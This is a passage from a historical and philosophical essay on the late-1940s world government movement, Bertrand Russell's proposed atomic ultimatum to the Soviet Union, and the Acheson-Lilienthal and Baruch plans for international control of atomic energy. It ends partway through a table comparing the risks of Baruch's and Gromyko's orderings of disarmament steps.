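Scientists raised money for related work through the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which Einstein chaired. In a fundraising appeal, the committee (1947) told the public that atomic energy could not fit into "the outmoded concept of narrow nationalisms". That November, Einstein sent out his second Atlantic article with one of the committee's letters.

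The campaign got furthest with politicians in June 1949, when members of the House of Representatives introduced House Concurrent Resolution 64. It would have made it "a fundamental objective" of American foreign policy to develop the United Nations into a world federation, with limited powers adequate to keep the peace. More than a hundred representatives eventually sponsored it, including John F. Kennedy and Gerald Ford, and about twenty senators backed a matching text. Sponsors risked little, because the resolution would not have bound the president or set a date, and they could defend it at home as support for the United Nations. The State Department opposed it, committees held hearings in 1949 and 1950, and neither chamber ever voted on it. Truman carried a few lines of Tennyson about "the Federation of the world" in his wallet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but he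 never made world federation his policy.

World government also had support in Europe. France in 1946 and Italy in 1947 adopted constitutions that accept limits on sovereignty for the sake of peace, provided that other countries do the same. No other country was offering to, so neither France nor Italy had to give up any sovereignty under these provisions.

### The Soviet scientists

The Soviet government had been hostile from the start. Fagley quotes the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, telling the United Nations at its first session in London that talk of revising the Charter was "dangerous". The best-known attack came in November 1947, when four leading Soviet scientists used the Moscow magazine New Times to reply to an open letter Einstein had written to the General Assembly. The Emergency Committee reprinted their letter alongside Einstein's answer for American readers the following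 year.

In *Doctor Einstein's Mistaken Notions* (1947), the Soviet scientists Vavilov, Frumkin and colleagues wrote respectfully about Einstein's work and motives but called "world government" a "flamboyant signboard" for the supremacy of capitalist monopolies. The Soviet Union had fought off foreign armies after the revolution and again in the recent war, they said, and now supporters of world government were asking it to surrender its independence voluntarily. The scientists argued that elections would not make such a government representative, because money decided elections in capitalist countries and millions of people in the colonies could not vote freely. They also thought that Einstein's readiness to go ahead without the Soviet Union would make conflict more likely.

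Nobody can tell how much of this the four believed. Sergei Vavilov, who signed first, was president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. His brother Nikolai, a famous plant geneticist, had died in a Soviet prison in 1943.

Einstein answered in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in early 1948. He granted that the Russians had suffered badly from foreign interference and that a socialist economy had advantages. But he denied that capitalism was the cause of every evil, and he doubted that socialism alone would prevent war. He wrote that unlimited sovereignty means each country keeps the right to pursue its aims by war. He found it strange that people who hated anarchy in economic life passionately defended it in relations between states. He argued that avoiding total destruction had to come before every other goal.

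This is a good answer to the charge that he was a tool of big business, and it exposes an inconsistency, but it does not address the practical objection. In 1947 the United States could usually count on a large majority in the United Nations, and a world legislature elected soon afterwards might well have been just as friendly to it. The Soviet Union would have given up its army to a body in which its main rival could expect to win votes. Russell had told the House of Lords two years earlier that nobody could expect the Russians to accept this. Weighted voting like Clark and Sohn's would have helped a little, but 30 votes would not have given the Soviet Union much protection when it was usually alone.

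### Does community have to come first?

American critics often agreed that world government would be desirable but objected to the order in which the federalists wanted to proceed. In 1943 an American contributor to The Spectator's *Factors of Cohesion* wrote that a world community has to grow and "cannot be manufactured". He thought it would need help to grow, and wanted the wartime alliance to supply a core of power around which it could form.

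Fagley applied this idea to the bomb. He and the Protestant churches he worked with supported world government as a distant goal, but he thought it was naive to believe that changing the structure would be enough. He pointed out that people in the American states and the Swiss cantons had conflicting interests and would not have federated without the awkward compromises in their constitutions. Federalists talked as if those compromises were the result of poor drafting.

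Fagley then attacked Cousins's "atomic solvent". He argued that Russians feared the American stockpile and Americans feared the stockpile that the Russians would soon have, rather than atomic war in general. Fear of that kind pushes countries apart. He reread the Federalist papers, the essays that defended the American constitution in 1787 and 1788, and found that they used the danger from Britain, France and Spain as an argument for union. The states had united against particular enemies, but the world as a whole has no foreign enemy, so it lacks the motive that produced earlier federations.

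His more immediate worry was that an attack on the veto might wreck the United Nations before it got going, and that work on constitutions would take time away from achievable measures such as inspection of the new weapons. He also thought that if people set up a world state before they shared enough values, it could fall into a civil war as bad as the war it was supposed to prevent.

The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr made the case against world government more famous. Niebuhr (1942) had already divided postwar planners into idealists, who wanted a single global government, and realists, who doubted that this was possible. In *The Illusion of World Government* (Foreign Affairs, April 1949), he reduced his objection to two claims. The first was that people cannot create a government simply by deciding to, although a conqueror can sometimes impose one. The second was that a government can do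 only so much to hold a community together. Most people obey the law because they already feel that they belong together, and police can deal with those who don't obey only while there are few of them. Niebuhr called this sense of belonging "social tissue" and thought the world had very little of it.

Niebuhr also accused the federalists of arguing that world government was possible because it was necessary. This was fair, since some of the Chicago group had said almost exactly that. Russell made no such claim, but he had no convincing account of how to establish a world government. Still, Niebuhr was not content with the world as it was. According to Sabella's *The Peril and Promise of World Community*, he saw a hard choice between taking the risks of building a world community and staying trapped in one global war after another.

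The federalists had several replies. The philosopher Susanne Langer thought the critics had missed how far the world was already bound together. In *World Law and World Reform*, she argued that business had outgrown the reach of any national law. Companies competed worldwide for raw materials and markets, but no court had authority to settle their disputes, so governments pressed their citizens' claims themselves. On this view, people needed shared laws because their affairs were already entangled, whether or not they liked one another. That is a good reason to want commercial courts, but a weaker one to expect Americans and Russians to share an army, since trade partners have often gone to war.

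Hutchins replied that law teaches people to live together, so government can help to create the community it needs. French history offers some support for this, because governments there did much to turn Bretons and Provençals into Frenchmen, through schools and conscription, long after bringing them under one crown. But kings had assembled France mostly by war and marriage, and Niebuhr had already allowed for imposed governments. It is much harder to find rival great powers that set up a common government by agreement and only then became a community.

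A minimalist could also say that a federation concerned only with arms needs less solidarity among its members than one that taxes and redistributes. This seems right until somebody disobeys. Then the federation has to send soldiers from some member countries to fight the people of another, and those soldiers have to be willing to go. Clark and Sohn tried to make such fighting rare by leaving nobody heavily armed. I see no better answer in the plans of the period, but it works only if disarmament has already succeeded.

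So the objection holds up well against voluntary world government in the 1940s, but it is less useful as a guide to what to do instead. Fagley recommended working together on economic and social problems, which would slowly create fellowship. People have done a lot of that work since 1946, but the great powers are still not close to forming a common government.

### Why the movement shrank

*The Resurgent Idea of World Government* dates the decline of the world government movement from late 1946, when the American plan for international control of atomic energy failed. After that, no state would trust its safety to a world government while others had bombs or were building them. This explains why the great powers would not agree, but not the timing of the decline, because the United World Federalists grew quickly for two more years and won most of their support in Congress in 1949.

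Events after the summer of 1949 fit better. The Soviet Union tested its bomb in August, ending the chance to found a world government before a second country had one. The Communists took power in China in October, and North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. American soldiers then fought in Korea under the United Nations flag, which the Security Council could authorise only because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings. Many people who had called the United Nations too weak now saw it as useful against communism. The federalists increasingly presented their own cause the same way, even though they had blamed war on the sovereignty of every nation, including the United States.

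The Cold War also made the cause risky to support. Veterans' and patriotic societies called the federalists disloyal. Many of the about twenty state legislatures that had passed resolutions in favour of world federation rescinded them. In the early 1950s Congress barred American contributions to any international organisation that promoted "one world government". Meyer, who had led the campaign at its height, joined the Central Intelligence Agency in 1951.

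Einstein held to his view. After Truman announced in January 1950 that the United States would work on a hydrogen bomb, Einstein (1950) called the hope of safety through national armament a "disastrous illusion" in *Arms Can Bring No Security*. But the Emergency Committee was already winding down. Lovin, in *Grand Illusions and Modest Proposal*, finds that by the beginning of 1955 people still discussed the federalists' constitutional questions, but mainly for their possible benefit to American prestige.

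Some of the critics later moved towards the federalists' premises. Around 1960, according to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau, another leading American realist, concluded that nuclear weapons had made a world state logically necessary. Neither could say how to create one when the United States and the Soviet Union would never agree to it.

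## Would it have been right to impose the new order by threat of war?

Russell had proposed a way around the Soviet refusal long before Niebuhr and Morgenthau encountered it. While only the United States had the bomb, the West could tell the Soviet Union to accept international control or face attack. Scholars still disagree about whether Russell called for a *preventive war*, which a state starts to stop a rival from becoming dangerous later, rather than to meet an attack that is about to come. He spoke or wrote publicly about Russia and war more than a dozen times between 1945 and 1948 and changed his mind along the way, so it helps to take the main texts in order.

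### From Brenan to Westminster School

On 1 September 1945 Russell wrote to a friend, Gamel Brenan, that the world could be saved only if the United States made war on Russia within two years and set up a world empire by means of the atomic bomb. He called this "a thing which I should not dream of advocating", and he was sure it would not happen. David Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, also quotes Russell's claim in the letter that Stalin had inherited Hitler's ambition to rule the world.

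Seven weeks later Russell did advocate something not very far from it. In "Humanity's Last Chance", an article for the British magazine Cavalcade, he proposed a confederation of nations that the Soviet Union would come under pressure to join. He gave four conditions for a justified war, which the philosopher Ray Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, summarises roughly as follows:

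1. A state refuses to join, and nobody can persuade it peacefully.
2. The confederation can win without completely exhausting itself.
3. The world government is democratic.
4. The purpose of the war is to set up a system in which wars are less likely than they are now.

Russell thought the Soviet Union might hesitate and then give way. If it refused, all four conditions would hold, and a *casus belli*, an occasion for war, "would not be difficult to find". That remark is awkward for his defenders, because no other reason would need to be found if the refusal were the reason for war.

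The same article offered a milder plan in case the first proved Utopian. The United States would keep its monopoly and protect any country that allied with it and made no bombs of its own. Perkins notes that this closely resembles NATO, the Western alliance founded in 1949.

Russell's threats probably came more from his distrust of Stalin and his regret at having supported appeasement of Hitler in the 1930s than from the Soviet refusal of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. He later explained the threats as a response to that refusal, but he had written the Cavalcade article months before the plan existed.

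Russell put the ultimatum most plainly in his talk to the Royal Empire Society on 3 December 1947. He wanted his federation of right-minded nations to tell Russia, "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you." He was inclined to think that Russia would acquiesce. If it did not, he thought the world might survive the war, provided it came soon, and emerge with a single government. Nicolson saw that this shocked some of the liberals in the audience. In an article published the next month, Russell called Soviet surrender "highly probable". Yet nine days before the talk he had told Einstein that the only hope of peace, "and that a slender one", lay in frightening Russia. He may already have been less confident in private than in public.

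By the spring of 1948 Russell was gloomier in public too. The Communists had taken power in Czechoslovakia in February. In March he repeated the threat but said he had "no opinion" on whether Moscow would comply. In April, in the magazine Horizon, he ranked the possible outcomes. He most wanted an agreement to divide the world into two zones, though he thought it unlikely. After that he preferred an early war that America won, then a war that Russia won, and last a draw. Ranking a Russian victory above a draw is odd for so fierce an anti-communist, but it fits the Hobbesian side of his thinking, because a draw would leave two armed rivals preparing to fight again.

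Walter Marseille, a psychiatrist in Berkeley, had meanwhile sent Russell a paper proposing that the West force inspection on the Soviet Union. In *BR to Walter W. Marseille, 5 May 1948*, Russell (1948) agreed with all its assumptions. But professional strategists had told him that neither air power nor atomic bombs could yet stop the Red Army from reaching the Straits of Dover. He expected that the first American bombs would have to fall on Western Europe, that most of its educated people would die in Soviet labour camps, and that the region would be "lost to civilization for centuries". Still, he wrote, "Even at such a price, I think war would be worth while." He did not think the Russians would yield without a war, though he hoped he was wrong.

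Russell's practical advice in the letter was to wait, although people usually quote it for those lines. The strategists had also told him that the West would be in a better position in a few years, and that Russia would still have no bomb by then. The Soviet Union tested a bomb less than sixteen months after the letter.

On 20 November 1948 Russell spoke at Westminster School in London. He advised the West to strengthen its alliance and hope the Russians would see that they could not win a war. Eventually, he said, the alliance "must impose itself upon the whole world". When somebody asked about Britain's chances of surviving another war, Russell replied that, if Russia kept up its aggressive policy, the West could fight before Russia had the bomb and win fairly swiftly, fight afterwards and win after frightful carnage, or submit. He dismissed submission and thought the choice between the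 other two was clear. Newspapers reported that he wanted to attack Russia. Nigel Lawson, a future chancellor of the exchequer who was there as a pupil, remembered the talk the same way decades later.

### What exactly did he advocate?

Perkins distinguishes three policies that critics have tended to run together:

- *Unconditional war*: the West should attack now or in the immediate future.
- *An ultimatum expected to succeed*: the West should go to war unless the Soviet Union accepts international controls, and it probably will accept them.
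- *An ultimatum expected to fail*: the West should make the same threat, but the Soviet Union will probably refuse.

The mathematician John von Neumann apparently held the first view, in favor of unconditional war. Blitz quotes him as saying, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" Russell described unconditional war in the Brenan letter but disowned it. His Royal Empire Society speech clearly describes an ultimatum expected to succeed. Perkins puts the Cavalcade article in the same group, which is a little generous because Russell did not say there how likely surrender was. The Marseille letter describes an ultimatum expected to fail, and Perkins believes it is the only one of that kind Russell ever endorsed. The Westminster talk fits none of the three views very well, because it contains no ultimatum and Russell's notorious answer compared possible wars without proposing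 to start one.

Perkins thinks the expectation of surrender matters morally, because someone who expects it is not choosing a policy he believes will lead to war. Lackey (1984), in *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*, called the Cavalcade article "a fairly straightforward call for preventive nuclear war". He thought that demanding that the Soviet Union give up its national sovereignty made the condition almost meaningless. Perkins replied that the Soviet Union would have given up only the right to arm and make war, and could have kept its socialism.

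Lackey replied with an analogy, which Blitz recounts in *Reply to Ray Perkins on Russell's Conditional Threat of War*. A maniac resolves to kill the next woman he meets in a pink polka-dot skirt. He is unlikely to meet one, but that hardly excuses him. The analogy is not very close, because the woman doesn't know that her clothes put her in danger, while an ultimatum is meant to let the other side avoid the war. A robber with a gun is a better comparison. If he sincerely expects his victim to hand over the money, he is less wicked than a murderer, but he still needs good grounds for expecting it. Russell offered very few grounds for expecting that the threat would work.

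Blitz goes further than Perkins and denies that Russell ever publicly advocated preventive war. He says Russell proposed threatening a war to prevent one. Perkins objects in *Russell and Preventive War* that this makes a threat sound like the worst Russia had to fear, when Russell's proposal meant that the West would attack if the threat failed.

The biographers are harsher. Alan Ryan wrote that Russell's message "always included the probability of war", and that only his tone varied, depending on whether he expected a long war or a short one. Ryan's claim is too strong for the years when Russell said he expected surrender, although Russell accepted the risk of war throughout. Ronald Clark granted that at Westminster Russell had not urged anyone to start a war "in so many words", but thought he came "perilously close". Andrew Bone, an editor of Russell's papers, seems about right when he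 suggests that the logical distance between advocating threats and supporting a strike if they failed "was never a great one".

### Denials and an admission

A week after the Westminster talk, Russell told The Observer that he had urged readiness to use force, not immediate war, but the dispute continued. In November 1950 the Cambridge University Labour Club, of which he was president, condemned his views on preventive war by 28 votes to 8. In his Nobel lecture the next month, he proposed that anyone who advocated a preventive war should spend two hours a day in a pool with mechanical sharks. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention".

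Marseille published the letter in 1954. Russell had given permission, he said, without considering what was in it. In 1959 John Freeman asked him on the BBC whether he had advocated a preventive war against Soviet Russia. "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it," Russell answered. He had hoped that the Soviet government would yield, but he accepted that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called".

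Russell also claimed that he had forgotten holding such a view until Marseille reminded him. This is hard to accept, because in 1951 he told the New Statesman that he had once hoped to use threats to get the Russians to accept the Baruch proposal. Clark thought he was hiding a warlike phase that embarrassed him as a peace campaigner. Perkins suspects that he admitted to the milder policy to draw attention away from the Marseille letter. Blitz blames old confusions and exasperation at being asked the same question for years.

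Russell's motives matter less than his admission to Freeman that he was not bluffing. The philosopher R.M. Hare argued that it can be right to threaten what it would be wrong to do. A bluffer could use that defence, but Russell could not, so anyone who defends his policy has to defend the war as well as the threat.

### Working out the sum

Lackey describes Russell's reasoning as utilitarian. On this reasoning, if the only choices are a small one-sided atomic war now and an enormous two-sided one later, people should prefer the small one because it is less bad. The chance of surrender strengthens the case for the ultimatum.

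Invented numbers help illustrate the argument. Let the loss in a later two-sided war be 100, and assume, in Russell's favor, that either a Soviet surrender or a Western victory removes the danger for good. The expected loss from the ultimatum is then the chance of refusal times the loss in the early war. The expected loss from waiting is the chance of a later war times 100.

| Chance of surrender | Loss in the early war | Chance of a later war if the West waits | Expected loss: ultimatum | Expected loss: waiting |
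|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20 | 90% | 6 | 90 |
| 10% | 60 | 90% | 54 | 90 |
| 70% | 20 | 10% | 6 | 10 |
| 10% | 20 | 10% | 18 | 10 |
| 70% | 60 | 10% | 18 | 10 |

The ultimatum is the better choice if a later war is 90 per cent likely, even when surrender is improbable and the early war would be terrible. If the chance of a later war is only 10 per cent, the ultimatum is better only when surrender is likely and the early war would be fairly mild. The case for the ultimatum therefore depends mainly on the chance of a later two-sided war, the premise that Russell had done least to support.

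This also explains how Russell could lose faith between December 1947 and May 1948 that the Soviets would surrender, and still think the war worth fighting. He thought a later war was nearly certain, so surrender would have been an added benefit, but his case didn't depend on it. Perkins's distinction therefore helps us judge how much to blame Russell, but helps much less in judging whether he was right.

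For anyone less certain of a later war, the other two estimates are important, and both were too optimistic. Russell had little reason to think that Stalin would back down. In 1947 the American diplomat George Kennan warned in Foreign Affairs that threats could put the Soviet government in a position where it felt unable to yield, even if it thought yielding was sensible. The historian Royden Harrison, whom Lippincott quotes, argued that a country that had just lost 20 million people defending its independence would not submit to an American peace. Moscow blockaded Berlin in 1948, before it had a bomb, so the American monopoly had not made it timid, although it ended the blockade the following May without a war. Nicolson also doubted that others would believe a peaceful country's threat to use the bomb, especially when Americans plainly felt guilty about Hiroshima.

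The war would probably not have been short either. Lackey puts the American stockpile at two bombs in 1945, nine in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and at most fifty in 1948. An American military study of 1949, the Harmon report, found that even a hundred accurately placed bombs could not stop the Red Army from moving west. The United States could not count on that accuracy. In exercises in 1947, nearly half of its strategic bomber force failed to take off, and in a mock night raid on Dayton, Ohio, the next year, no bomber completed its mission as planned. Lackey concludes that a preventive war in 1948 would have massacred Russian civilians and left the Soviet Union occupying continental Western Europe.

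Russell could not have known the size of the stockpile, which was secret. But the strategists had told him in the spring about the danger to Western Europe. When a listener at Westminster asked in November why he expected a short war, he answered that "some people who knew" had told him atomic bombs would very quickly defeat the Russian war effort. He may have been talking to different people by November. Still, he had told Marseille something very different six months earlier, and it would have been more honest to tell his audience that experts disagreed.

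The danger to Europe also weakened the case for hurrying. Papers Past's *Europe's Fate in New War* reports an October 1947 lecture in Amsterdam in which Russell predicted that if war came after Russia had a store of atomic bombs, Russian troops would occupy the western Continent and Western Europe would be finished. By May 1948 he expected much the same even from a war in which Russia had no bombs. An early war would still have spared the United States, and perhaps the rest of the world, but it was no longer obviously better for Western Europeans than a late one.

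### Could the new order have been legitimate?

A sum of expected losses doesn't account for who would bear them or who would decide to risk them. The people of Moscow, Leningrad and Western Europe would have borne most of the loss, and none of them would have had a say. Russell could reply that, in his view, governments begin in conquest and win consent later. The best evidence for this view comes from West Germany and Japan, which were then adopting constitutions under foreign occupation and have kept them since. But the Allies had completely defeated both countries first. A Soviet Union that gave in to an ultimatum would have kept its army and its secret police, and would have had a serious grievance. It would have been more like Germany after 1919, which rearmed as soon as it dared.

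It is also unclear how much Russell was asking the Soviet Union to give up. Perkins relies on Russell's public assurance that member states could keep their own form of government, but Russell told Marseille that "Communism must be wiped out". A Soviet leader who suspected that this was the real aim had good reason to refuse, and to expect further demands if he gave way.

*Justifying Preventive Force* (2005), part of a debate in the journal Ethics & International Affairs, offers a modern reply to Nicolson's question about who would judge between good and bad nations. It defends the view that preventive force could be justified if the decision came from an appropriate institutional process. In 1947 the obvious institution was the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. A body that could approve the ultimatum over a great power's objection would already have been much of the new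 order the ultimatum was supposed to create. Without such a body, the West would have judged its own case, which is what federalists such as Reves objected to sovereign states doing.

The American government considered preventive war and rejected it for related reasons. NSC-68, its secret strategy paper of April 1950, warned that responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive". It added that many people, particularly in Western Europe, would doubt that the war was just, which would make it hard to build a satisfactory international order afterwards. The paper was discussing an attack without an ultimatum. An ultimatum would have given the Russians a choice, but the same doubts would have remained if they had refused and the United States had bombed them.

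### August 1949

On 3 September 1949, after the Berlin crisis had eased, Russell again argued in the New Leader that the West should insist on international control while it still could, "even to the point of war, if necessary". The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb five days earlier, but nobody in the West had announced it yet.

After the test, the Soviet Union still had very few bombs and no good way of delivering them to America, so a determined follower of Russell's argument could have said that the West should hurry even more. But Western governments had just learned how badly they could misjudge Soviet progress, and London was within reach. This made it much harder to claim that a war would meet Russell's second condition, that the West could win without exhausting itself.

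Russell changed his mind gradually. The Spectator (1996) argues that he repeated and extended his view in 1950, and gave it up only after the Soviet Union had a hydrogen bomb too. Perkins denies that Russell was still advocating preventive war by then, but agrees that he still preferred war to Soviet rule over the world. In October 1954, replying to the publication of his letter to Marseille, Russell wrote that people who still advocated war seemed to him to be living in "a fool's paradise".

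## Could atomic energy alone be placed under an international authority?

People who wanted international control of atomic energy asked for much less than the world federalists, and they did not need to threaten war. They proposed to put one technology under an international body and leave states with their ordinary armies and most of their sovereignty. The American government adopted a plan of this kind in 1946, and the United Nations did not formally give up on it until 1952.

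### Bohr and the Chicago scientists

Niels Bohr had the idea of international control before the first atomic bomb was built. He escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and became an adviser to the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) record in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that he took his worries about a postwar arms race to Churchill in May 1944 and to Roosevelt that August. Bohr warned in a memorandum for Roosevelt that without an agreement on control, a "perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage.

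Bohr cared most about timing. He wanted the United States and Britain to tell the Soviet government about the project, and raise the question of control, before they had a finished weapon. Once the Americans had the bomb, and especially once they had used it, the same approach would look like a demand from the stronger side. He also thought that any serious control would require countries to open their laboratories and factories to one another. He expected this openness to help well beyond atomic energy, because much of the suspicion between governments came from not knowing what the others were doing. He said little about who would run the system or what its rules would be.

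Bohr irritated Churchill, who did not see why a bigger bomb should change the principles of war. Roosevelt was friendlier, but when he and Churchill met at Hyde Park in September, they agreed to keep the project secret and to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians.

Soviet spies had been reporting on the atomic bomb project for years, so telling Stalin that it existed would have done less harm than Churchill feared. Stalin also knew that his allies were hiding it from him. Truman mentioned a powerful new weapon to him, almost in passing, at Potsdam less than two weeks before Hiroshima. Nobody tried being open with Stalin in 1944, though it might well have failed to win him over.

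In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote a report for Stimson. According to *Lecture 5 Part 1* (2021), notes for a course on nuclear policy, the Franck Report was one of two in which project scientists argued that attackers would always get through to the largest cities, so the aggressor would always win. Franck's group wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before using it on Japan. They argued that a government that had used such a weapon by surprise would find it hard to convince others that it wanted to abolish it.

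The Franck Report also sketched two methods of control. An international board could ration uranium ore so that no country had enough to make bombs, but then no country would have enough for atomic power either. Alternatively, countries could mine as much as they liked while the board tracked every pound. The government used the bomb without a demonstration, but its planners began with something like the second method when they considered international control six months later.

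### Why inspectors would not be enough

In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee led by his under secretary, Dean Acheson, to work out what safeguards the United States needed. The committee appointed five consultants. David Lilienthal, their chairman, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power and development agency, and Robert Oppenheimer had directed the Los Alamos laboratory that built the bomb. The other three were executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) wrote in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that they had first expected only to list options with their strengths and weaknesses. But after about seven weeks, all five agreed on a single plan.

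The Acheson-Lilienthal Report first considered the obvious scheme, in which countries would promise not to make bombs and international inspectors would check. Its unanimous conclusion was that this offered "no prospect of security".

The trouble was that peaceful and military work overlapped, as Truman, Attlee and King had already acknowledged. A reactor that runs on ordinary uranium to make electricity also makes plutonium, and a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can enrich it for bombs. If a treaty bans only the bombs, a country can legally do most of the work of making them. Inspectors then have to find out how a plant's owners intend to use its product, even though the owners may not have decided.

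The consultants also cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which separates the uranium used in bombs from the more common kind, would need 300 inspectors. Inspectors would have to question people of every rank and keep track of where a country's scientists, and probably its students, worked. The consultants thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. Few able physicists would want the job, because it gave them a motive "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind the people they were watching, and they could not look intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

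Even excellent inspectors would constantly have to question the good faith of governments, and a country that suspected another of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat too. Russell made this argument against paper prohibitions, and the consultants thought national rivalry would defeat inspectors as well. Their conclusion was probably too sweeping, since the International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected national plants for decades. However, the great powers have never trusted the agency with their own safety.

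### What counts as dangerous

The consultants proposed taking the dangerous work away from states altogether. This required them to define which work was dangerous, and the physics made this easier. Uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. Reactors can turn thorium, another heavy metal, into bomb material, but only with a good deal of uranium to start the process. An authority that controlled all the uranium would therefore control atomic weapons.

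They called an activity dangerous if it helped to solve one of the main problems in making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, and turning these into a weapon. The following work would therefore belong to an international authority:

- prospecting for uranium, mining it and refining it, and to a lesser extent thorium
- enriching uranium
- running the reactors that make plutonium and the plants that extract it
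- research on atomic explosives

Countries and companies could do nearly everything else, some of it under licence. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors, and eventually operate power stations on "denatured" fuel, which is fissile material mixed with a substance that makes it unusable in bombs unless a fairly complex plant removes that substance. The consultants estimated that a government that diverted the fuel from one of these stations might need two or three years to make a few bombs. But only the authority could run the plants that made the fuel, and those plants would generate about as much power as the stations that used it, so the authority would control about half of the world's atomic power.

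Denaturing was the weakest part of the scheme. The State Department published the report on 28 March 1946, and the public soon had questions about it. On 9 April the department announced in a press release that General Groves had brought together leading project scientists to assess how much safety denaturing provided (Department of State, 1946). Denaturing works fairly well for uranium but badly for plutonium. In 1962 the United States exploded a device made with what it later described as reactor-grade plutonium.

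The consultants also made some scientific mistakes, though these mattered less. They thought people might never reproduce the sun's reactions on earth. Hydrogen bombs soon did, but control of uranium would have covered those bombs too, because each needs an atomic bomb to set it off. Uranium also turned out to be much more common than American planners had assumed, which would have given the authority far more ground to watch.

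### An authority that owns the mines

The consultants called the new body the Atomic Development Authority. It would be a United Nations agency with staff from many countries. It would own or lease every useful uranium deposit and run all the dangerous plants.

Ownership by the authority would make violations much easier to recognise. If only the authority may mine uranium, any other mine is a violation, and inspectors don't have to establish where the ore is going, as they would if countries could mine it for peaceful purposes. The consultants thought that a whole secret programme, from mine to bomb, would be too large to hide. A government might conceal one part of it, but the authority would only need to find one part to know that something was wrong.

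The authority would also understand the industry it was policing. Its geologists would know where the uranium was, and its engineers would visit licensed reactors to help run them and would see what was going on there. It would do all the world's research on atomic explosives so that it recognised new dangers first. The people appointed to prevent bombs would therefore become the experts in making them, which is a little uncomfortable, but the consultants thought that ignorance would be more dangerous.

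If the authority suspected that a country had a hidden plant that its inspectors had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to an international court, which would ask the government to let them in. The consultants did not say what would happen if the government refused. They also left negotiators to decide how to compensate mine owners, how to price the electricity, and who would supervise the authority. They thought the Security Council might supervise it, but did not discuss how the veto would affect this.

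### A year's warning

The authority could not defend its plants against the countries that hosted them. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* said a United Nations guard would be little more than a token, so it proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among countries. If one government seized those on its own soil, the others would have similar ones on theirs. The report estimated that after a seizure, a country would need "a year or more" to make enough bombs to affect the outcome of a war.

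Atomic war would therefore still have been possible under the plan, but an open race to build bombs would have replaced the danger of a surprise attack. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study written for a committee of the House of Representatives, reports that Acheson and James Conant, a chemist on his committee, both thought of the plan mainly as a "warning device". This partly meets Russell's objection that a ban on the bomb would collapse as soon as a war began. The ban would still collapse, but both sides would have plants to seize, so neither would be starting from nothing.

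One country might have a head start, however. Suppose a country needs twelve months after seizing a plant to make a useful number of bombs, and its rivals take two months to respond by seizing theirs. If neither side has prepared, the aggressor has the only bombs for two months. If it has secretly done six months of the work in advance, it has bombs after six months and its rivals have them after fourteen, which gives it a monopoly for eight months. That might be long enough to win the war. The easiest work to do in advance would be preparing to shape the metal and assemble the weapons, because the workshops for this are much smaller than a mine or an enrichment plant and the authority would be less likely to notice them.

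It was also unclear what a fair distribution of plants would be. Equal shares for the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union would have put no single country ahead, but Stalin would have seen three Western shares against his one.

### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Wu explains that the administration wanted someone the Senate would trust. The chairman of its Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm Baruch without a hearing after receiving written assurance that there would be no treaty and no disclosures without safeguards. Baruch resented the publication of the consultants' report because he did not want to be a "messenger boy". The consultants declined to stay on under him, partly so they would be free to criticise him.

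Baruch kept most of their plan when he spoke to the commission on 14 June 1946, including the authority, its control of uranium and its monopoly of dangerous work. The speech, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), made two important changes. The first was that the treaty would set penalties for having a bomb, seizing a plant or obstructing the authority, and no permanent member of the Security Council could block them: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He argued there would be no time for a long debate, because a country that seized a plant might have a bomb in twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret.

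Baruch had found a real gap in the consultants' plan, which provided warning of violations but said little about who would respond. But it is hard to see how abolishing the veto would have helped if the violator was a great power. Punishing the Soviet Union or the United States would have meant a world war, and governments would not have based the decision to fight one on voting rules. The change might have mattered more if the violator was a small country with a powerful friend on the Council. The Soviet Union expected to lose most votes, so it saw the change as legal permission for its rivals to attack it. Baruch's proposal therefore gave Moscow a strong reason to refuse while adding very little enforcement.

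The second change was to the order of steps. The consultants had let negotiators decide when the United States would stop making bombs. Acheson's committee wrote in its covering letter only that this would have to happen at some stage. Baruch announced that the United States would stop only once the system of control was working and the punishments were in place. It would then also dispose of the bombs it had and give the authority everything it knew about producing them.

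### Gromyko's reply

Five days later Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed nearly the reverse. According to Wu, Gromyko wanted countries to begin by signing a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons, and to destroy all existing bombs within three months of concluding it. Each country would pass its own laws to punish violators. Committees would meanwhile study how to exchange scientific information and how to ensure compliance. Gromyko opposed any weakening of the veto.

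Joseph Nogee, a historian of Soviet policy whom Wu quotes, thought Gromyko's proposal was "no plan at all" because Gromyko was deliberately vague about control. But the proposal clearly required the Americans to give up their bombs within a few months, while the Soviet Union, which admitted to having no atomic weapons, would give up nothing that anyone could check.

### Who would be exposed?

The quarrel over the order of steps was serious because each order would endanger a different country if the other side cheated or changed its mind halfway through.

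| Step | Who would be exposed |
|---|---|
| **Baruch's order** | |
| The Americans explain enough of the science for others to judge the plan | The United States, slightly. The information might save a rival up to a year out of five |
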